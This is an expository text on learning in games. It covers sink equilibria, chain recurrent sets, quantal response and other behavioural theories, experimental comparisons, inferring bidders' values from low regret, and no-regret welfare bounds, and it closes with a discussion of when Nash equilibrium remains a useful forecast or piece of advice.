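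In *Game Dynamics as the Meaning of a Game*, Papadimitriou and Piliouras study a version of multiplicative weights with small random shocks, in which an action disappears when its probability reaches zero and players at a pure outcome occasionally try another action. They prove that this process almost certainly ends in a sink. In the A-B-C game, typical learners should therefore end up either at (C, C) or switching between A and B. Play should not settle at the equilibrium with probabilities 3/11, 3/11 and 5/11 unless the players start there and nothing disturbs them, or they use an unusual rule such as a random search that stops at any equilibrium it finds.

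### Which sink, and how often

To predict which sink the players will reach, a forecaster needs to know where they start and how they choose among improving moves. The table gives the chance of ending at (C, C) under three assumptions. The last column assumes that play is equally likely to start at any of the nine outcomes.

| How the next move comes about | Starting with exactly one player on C | Starting anywhere |
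|---|---|---|
| A random player makes a best reply | 50% | 33% |
| Every improving move is equally likely | 33% | 26% |
| Moves are likelier the more they gain | 37.5% | 28% |

The last row follows *Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024), in which the probability of a move is proportional to the gain. At (A, C), Row gains 3 by moving to C, while Column gains 1 by moving to A and 4 by moving to B, so the chance of reaching (C, C) is 3/8. Hakim and colleagues give an algorithm that finds these chances for every starting outcome in on the order of $E^{4/3}$ steps, where *E* is the number of arrows. When players can start from mixed strategies, they estimate the chances by simulation instead.

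Finding the sinks takes time nearly proportional to the size of the payoff table, whereas finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. But payoff tables grow exponentially with the number of players, and a game with 30 players and two actions each already has about a billion outcomes. Researchers can describe some large games more briefly, for example by listing which players affect each other, but Hakim and colleagues note that finding the sinks from such a description is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and it contains all of NP. Mirrokni and Skopalik (2009) studied how hard it is merely to check whether a given outcome belongs to a sink in *On the Complexity of Nash Dynamics and Sink equilibria*.

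A sink also forecasts frequencies poorly. In lopsided matching pennies, all four outcomes form a single cycle. If a randomly chosen player makes a best reply at each step, play leaves every outcome at the same rate, so each occurs a quarter of the time. The prediction is therefore that both players choose heads half the time, whether Row's larger prize is 3 or 9, because the arrows show only which switches raise a player's payoff, not by how much.

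### Chain recurrent sets

Players who adjust their probabilities gradually don't jump between pure outcomes, so they need a more general description. Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, take one from a theorem that Charles Conley published in 1978. Suppose Alice simulates a learning rule on a computer, and Bob can choose the rounding error at every step. A pair of strategies is chain recurrent if Bob can always bring the simulation back to it, however precise Alice's computer is. More formally, if the rule takes strategies *x* to *f*(*x*), then for every *ε* > 0 there must be a sequence that starts and ends at the pair and satisfies

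$$|x_{k+1}-f(x_k)|<\varepsilon$$

at each step. Conley proved that every path approaches the set of such points.

How useful this is for forecasting depends on the game. Under the replicator dynamic, players in matching pennies move around closed loops. Bob can push them from one loop to the next and back, so every pair of strategies is chain recurrent and the theorem excludes nothing. In potential games, where a single function rises whenever a player makes an improving move, only the rest points are chain recurrent.

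In the A-B-C game, all mixtures of A and B belong to one connected set of this kind. The outcome (C, C) and the unstable equilibrium are also chain recurrent, since players exactly at either point don't move. But Papadimitriou and Piliouras count a set as an outcome of the game only if players can't leave it through arbitrarily small pushes. They would exclude the unstable equilibrium because a tiny push can send players away from it for good.

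They hoped that the sinks of the graph would identify these sets. Oliver Biggar and Iman Shames later proved that every attractor of the replicator dynamic, meaning a smallest set that draws in all nearby starting points, contains at least one sink. They also conjectured that each attractor contains exactly one, which Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025) disproved in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*.

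Their three-player example shows what the arrows miss. Each player chooses 0 or 1, and everyone earns 1 if an odd number of players choose 1, and nothing otherwise. Starting from all zeros, any player gains by switching to 1. That leaves exactly one player on 1, which is a pure equilibrium, so improving moves by one player at a time never lead from all zeros to all ones. But suppose all three give 1 the same small probability *w*. Under the replicator dynamic, *w* then changes at rate

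$$\dot w = w(1-w)(2w-1)^2.$$

The players approach *w* = 1/2 together, and a tiny push upwards then sends them to all ones. Biggar and Papadimitriou place this inside a larger game where all zeros belongs to one sink and all ones to another, so any attractor that contains the first sink must also contain the second.

The A-B-C prediction still holds because a sink that contains every combination of some set of actions for each player is always an attractor. For other sinks in two-player games, Biggar and Papadimitriou give a test that only requires checking blocks of two actions per player. In each block with exactly three outcomes in the sink, the test adds up the two players' gains from leaving the outcome diagonally opposite the missing one. If this sum is never more than zero, the sink gives an attractor. Shapley's game passes this test. No efficient method is known for finding the attractors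 of every two-player game.

### Sinks and what players earn

Economists and computer scientists often judge a game by its price of anarchy, the best possible total payoff divided by the total in the worst Nash equilibrium. In the A-B-C game, the best total is 4 and the unstable equilibrium gives 8/11, so the price of anarchy is 5.5. Goemans and colleagues proposed the "price of sinking", which replaces the worst equilibrium with the worst sink. The A-B cycle always gives a total of 3, so the price of sinking is only 4/3. The price of anarchy is higher because it uses an equilibrium that learners don't reach.

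Equilibrium analysis can also be too optimistic. In an example from Goemans and colleagues, each of *n* players has one socially responsible action and several irresponsible ones. Whatever actions the others choose, the best reply is an irresponsible one, so if players keep making best replies, they all become irresponsible and social value falls to about 1/*n* of the best possible. But which irresponsible action is best depends on the others' choices, so any particular one has a low expected payoff against players who randomise. Most players are therefore responsible in a mixed equilibrium, and the price of anarchy is close to 1.

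Cycling can also make players better off. Biggar and Papadimitriou cite a proof by Robert Kleinberg and co-authors that payoffs on the six-outcome cycle in a family of games like Jordan's can be arbitrarily higher than in the Nash equilibrium. *Quality of Non-Convergent Best Response Processes in Multi-Agent Systems through Sink Equilibrium* (2024) derives guarantees on the price of sinking for systems of agents whose interests are not fully aligned.

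### Quantal response equilibrium

To predict frequencies, a theory has to use the sizes of the payoffs. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium in 1995. Players in this theory make mistakes, but make expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. In its most common form, a player chooses action *a* with probability

$$p(a)=\frac{e^{\lambda u(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda u(b)}},$$

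where *u*(*a*) is the expected payoff of *a* against the other players' probabilities, which must satisfy the same formula. If *λ* is zero, players choose at random. As *λ* grows, they come closer to always playing a best reply. Researchers usually estimate *λ* from data, so the theory needs some past choices as well as the payoffs.

For the A-B-C game with *λ* = 1, there is only one solution, in which both players choose C about 5% of the time and A and B about 47% each. With *λ* = 2 there are three solutions, in which the players choose C about 0.3%, 53% or 99.5% of the time. The middle solution is a noisy version of the unstable equilibrium, so quantal response doesn't rule that equilibrium out, and a forecaster still needs a theory of learning to do so.

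The quantal response formula explains some of what people do in lopsided games. In Goeree and Holt's matching pennies game with a 320-cent prize, students played top 96% of the time as Row and left 16% of the time as Column. With *λ* = 0.05 per cent of payoff, the formula predicts 82% and 22%. It captures Row's shift towards the larger prize, but no value of *λ* raises the predicted frequency of top above about 85%.

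### A contest between five theories

Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary concepts for experimental 2x2-games*, compared Nash and quantal response equilibrium with three other theories. In one, action-sampling equilibrium, players look at a few of their opponents' past actions and choose a best reply to that sample. In another, payoff-sampling equilibrium, players try each of their own actions a few times and choose the one that gave the higher payoff.

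Impulse balance equilibrium assumes that players look back at what they could have earned. In lopsided matching pennies, a Row who played tails against heads missed 3 and feels an impulse of that size towards heads. A Row who played heads against tails missed 1 and feels an impulse towards tails. Writing *p* and *q* for Row's and Column's probabilities of heads, the impulses balance when

$$3(1-p)q=p(1-q), \qquad pq=(1-p)(1-q).$$

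The second equation, for Column, gives *q* = 1 − *p*. Together, the equations give *p* = 63% and *q* = 37%. The theory also counts losses double when a player falls below the payoff a single action could guarantee, but this makes no difference here because that payoff is zero.

| Theory | Row plays heads | Column plays heads |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 25% |
| Quantal response, *λ* = 2 | 67% | 34% |
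| Action sampling, samples of seven | 61% | 27% |
| Payoff sampling, one trial of each action | 56% | 44% |
| Impulse balance | 63% | 37% |

Every theory except Nash predicts that Row will favour the larger prize. This makes it easy to test Nash against the others, but much harder to tell the others apart.

Selten and Chmura ran 12 games whose only equilibrium was mixed. Six were constant-sum games, in which the players' payoffs always added up to the same total. Twelve separate groups played each constant-sum game, and six played each of the others. According to the working paper (Selten and Chmura, 2005), each group had four players in each role, who were matched at random over 200 rounds. In that version, impulse balance ranked first, followed by action sampling with samples of seven, quantal response and Nash.

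Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games: Comment*, corrected computational errors in the 2008 comparison. They found that Nash equilibrium fitted clearly worse than the other four concepts, which did about equally well. They also pointed out that impulse balance had an advantage because it includes loss aversion. When they added loss aversion to the other three alternatives, all three beat impulse balance.

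Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) accepted the corrections but still concluded that quantal response did worse than both sampling theories and no better than impulse balance. Impulse balance has no parameter to fit, unlike the other three, so equal accuracy counts somewhat in its favour. The dispute did not settle how the alternatives rank, but both sides found that Nash did worst.

### Learning models and machine learning

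These theories predict fixed frequencies, so they can't describe how play changes. A learning model can, if the forecaster knows how players start and how quickly they adjust. In experience-weighted attraction (EWA), the parameter *δ* sets how much people learn from payoffs they could have had. Suppose Row plays A against B in the A-B-C game and earns nothing, although playing B would have earned 3. With *δ* = 0, Row ignores the missed 3, as in simple reinforcement learning. With *δ* = 0.5, Row counts 1.5 of it, and with *δ* = 1 all of it, as in fictitious play.

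Pangallo and colleagues report that EWA fits experimental data very well. But a model with several adjustable parameters should fit past data well, so predicting new games is a better test. In 1998 Ido Erev and Alvin Roth collected experiments of at least 100 rounds on games with a single mixed equilibrium. They predicted each experiment using parameters estimated from the others, and even a one-parameter reinforcement model predicted better than equilibrium.

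It is harder to tell which learning rule people use. In 2001 Timothy Salmon generated artificial data from known learning rules and found that standard statistical methods often failed to identify the right one. A model can therefore forecast average choices well without showing how people learn. This is a problem for games with several sinks, because two rules that fit the same data may lead to different sinks in a new game.

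Machine learning can show how much existing theories leave unexplained. In 2025 Jian-Qiao Zhu, Joshua Peterson, Benjamin Enke and Thomas Griffiths published a study of more than 90,000 human decisions in over 2,400 computer-generated two-player games. A neural network trained on these decisions predicted choices better than the leading behavioural theories. The researchers then built a more interpretable model, which suggested that people's ability to find a best reply and to reason about others depends heavily on how complex the game is, a pattern that a single *λ* for all games would not capture.

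The network needs a lot of data from similar games. The study covered only people's first choices, before they had a chance to learn, so its data can't show whether the network predicts choices after 100 rounds. Such a network could still provide the starting point for a learning model.

### Inferring values from low regret

Researchers studying markets, by contrast, often see the choices but not the payoffs, as with the Overture search auctions. In 2015 Denis Nekipelov, Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos showed how to infer bidders' values by assuming only that the bidders have low regret, without assuming equilibrium.

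Suppose an advertiser's varying bids bring an average of 60 clicks a day for €18. The auction records show that a fixed low bid would have brought 40 clicks for €6, and a fixed high bid 80 clicks for €34. If each click is worth *v* euros and daily regret is at most *r*, then

$$40v-6\le 60v-18+r, \qquad 80v-34\le 60v-18+r.$$

With *r* = 0, *v* must be between €0.60 and €0.80. Allowing regret of €2 a day widens the range to €0.50 to €0.90. The method therefore gives a set of pairs of value and regret that fit the data, which Hartline calls the rationalizable set. To get a single estimate, a researcher can choose the value with the lowest regret, which is €0.70 here.

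Nekipelov and co-authors applied the method to advertisers on Microsoft's search engine and estimated that they typically bid about 60% of what a click was worth to them. Nobody could check this estimate against the true values, so in 2017 Noam Nisan and Gali Noti tested the method on a laboratory auction in which they had assigned the values themselves. The method was at least as accurate as methods that assume equilibrium. Its assumption that players keep their regret low held for players with high values but not for those with low values, who bid far too much.

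The calculation also assumes that rivals would have bid the same if the advertiser had used a fixed bid. In a bidding cycle, where each side responds to the other within minutes, they probably would have bid differently. Low regret then shows that no fixed bid would have done much better against the rivals' recorded bids, but not that the advertiser chose a good strategy against rivals who react.

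### Guarantees for all no-regret play

Low regret can also guarantee a minimum total payoff without any prediction of what the players will do. Tim Roughgarden gave a general method in 2009, building on earlier work by Avrim Blum and co-authors. Let *W*(*s*) be the social value of outcome *s*, which must be at least the sum of the players' payoffs, and let *s*\* be the best outcome. Suppose that for some positive numbers *α* and *β*, every outcome *s* satisfies

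$$\sum_i u_i(s_i^*,s_{-i})\ge \alpha W(s^*)-\beta W(s).$$

The left side adds up what each player would earn by switching alone to their part of the best outcome. A player with no regret earns at least as much on average as by making that switch in every round. Averaging over rounds therefore gives $\bar W\ge\alpha W(s^*)-\beta\bar W$, where $\bar W$ is average social value, and so

$$\bar W\ge\frac{\alpha}{1+\beta}W(s^*).$$

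The example with responsible and irresponsible actions is in the class of games with *α* = *β* = 1. No-regret players in that game achieve at least half the best possible value, whereas players who make best replies to the current outcome can get as little as 1/*n* of it. This matters in market design because the same payoffs can produce very different results depending on how participants learn.

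A similar bound covers traffic games in which delay rises linearly with the number of drivers. If drivers have no regret, their total delay is at most 2.5 times the minimum. In the earlier example with two drivers and two roads, total delay is 3 in the mixed equilibrium and 2 in the best outcome, so the ratio is 1.5.

The bounds can be loose because they cover every kind of no-regret play. In the A-B-C game, some fixed action always earns at least 4/11 a round against the opponent's long-run frequencies, so two players with no regret together earn at least 8/11 a round. The unstable equilibrium gives exactly that total, so low regret alone cannot guarantee more, although typical learners earn a total of at least 3.

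### The case for Nash equilibrium

Milionis and colleagues call Nash equilibria "fundamentally incomplete as predictors of long-term player behavior". That is fair about day-to-day play, but equilibrium often predicts averages better. In O'Neill's card game and in professional tennis, average choices or win rates were close to the equilibrium prediction even though players' choices depended on earlier ones. If no-regret learners in the A-B-C game end up using only A and B, their payoffs always add up to 3. The theorem for zero-sum games then applies, so their average strategies approach half A and half B.

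Papadimitriou and Piliouras reply that an experiment produces outcomes, not time averages. Whether outcomes or averages matter depends on the purpose of the forecast. A tax authority planning next year's audits can work with averages, but someone about to play the next round wants to know what the opponent will do next. Averages also aren't always close to equilibrium, as Shapley's game and Selten and Chmura's experiments show.

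Another argument for equilibrium is that it is the only forecast everyone could believe without wanting to change their own behaviour. For example, if Column knows that Row will make a best reply to Column's last action, Column can switch between A and B every round and earn 3 each time. Papadimitriou and Piliouras acknowledge this objection and answer that a player who exploits the pattern is following a new learning rule, which a good theory should also cover. Their theorem about noisy multiplicative weights doesn't yet do so. This argument is a good reason to forecast equilibrium for well-informed players, but laboratory subjects and bidding software often don't have such a forecast.

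Equilibrium is also useful as advice. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least its equilibrium payoff on average against any opponent, including one who cycles or makes mistakes. A poker program can therefore use such a strategy without predicting how its opponent will play.

In general-sum games, an equilibrium strategy may not be safe. If Row mixes A and B evenly in the A-B-C game and Column chooses C, Row gets −1. Row can guarantee the most by playing A, B and C with probabilities 3/11, 3/11 and 5/11, which earns 4/11 on average whatever Column does. Learners move away from this equilibrium mix, so it is a poor forecast of play, but it can still be the safest choice for a player who knows nothing about the opponent.
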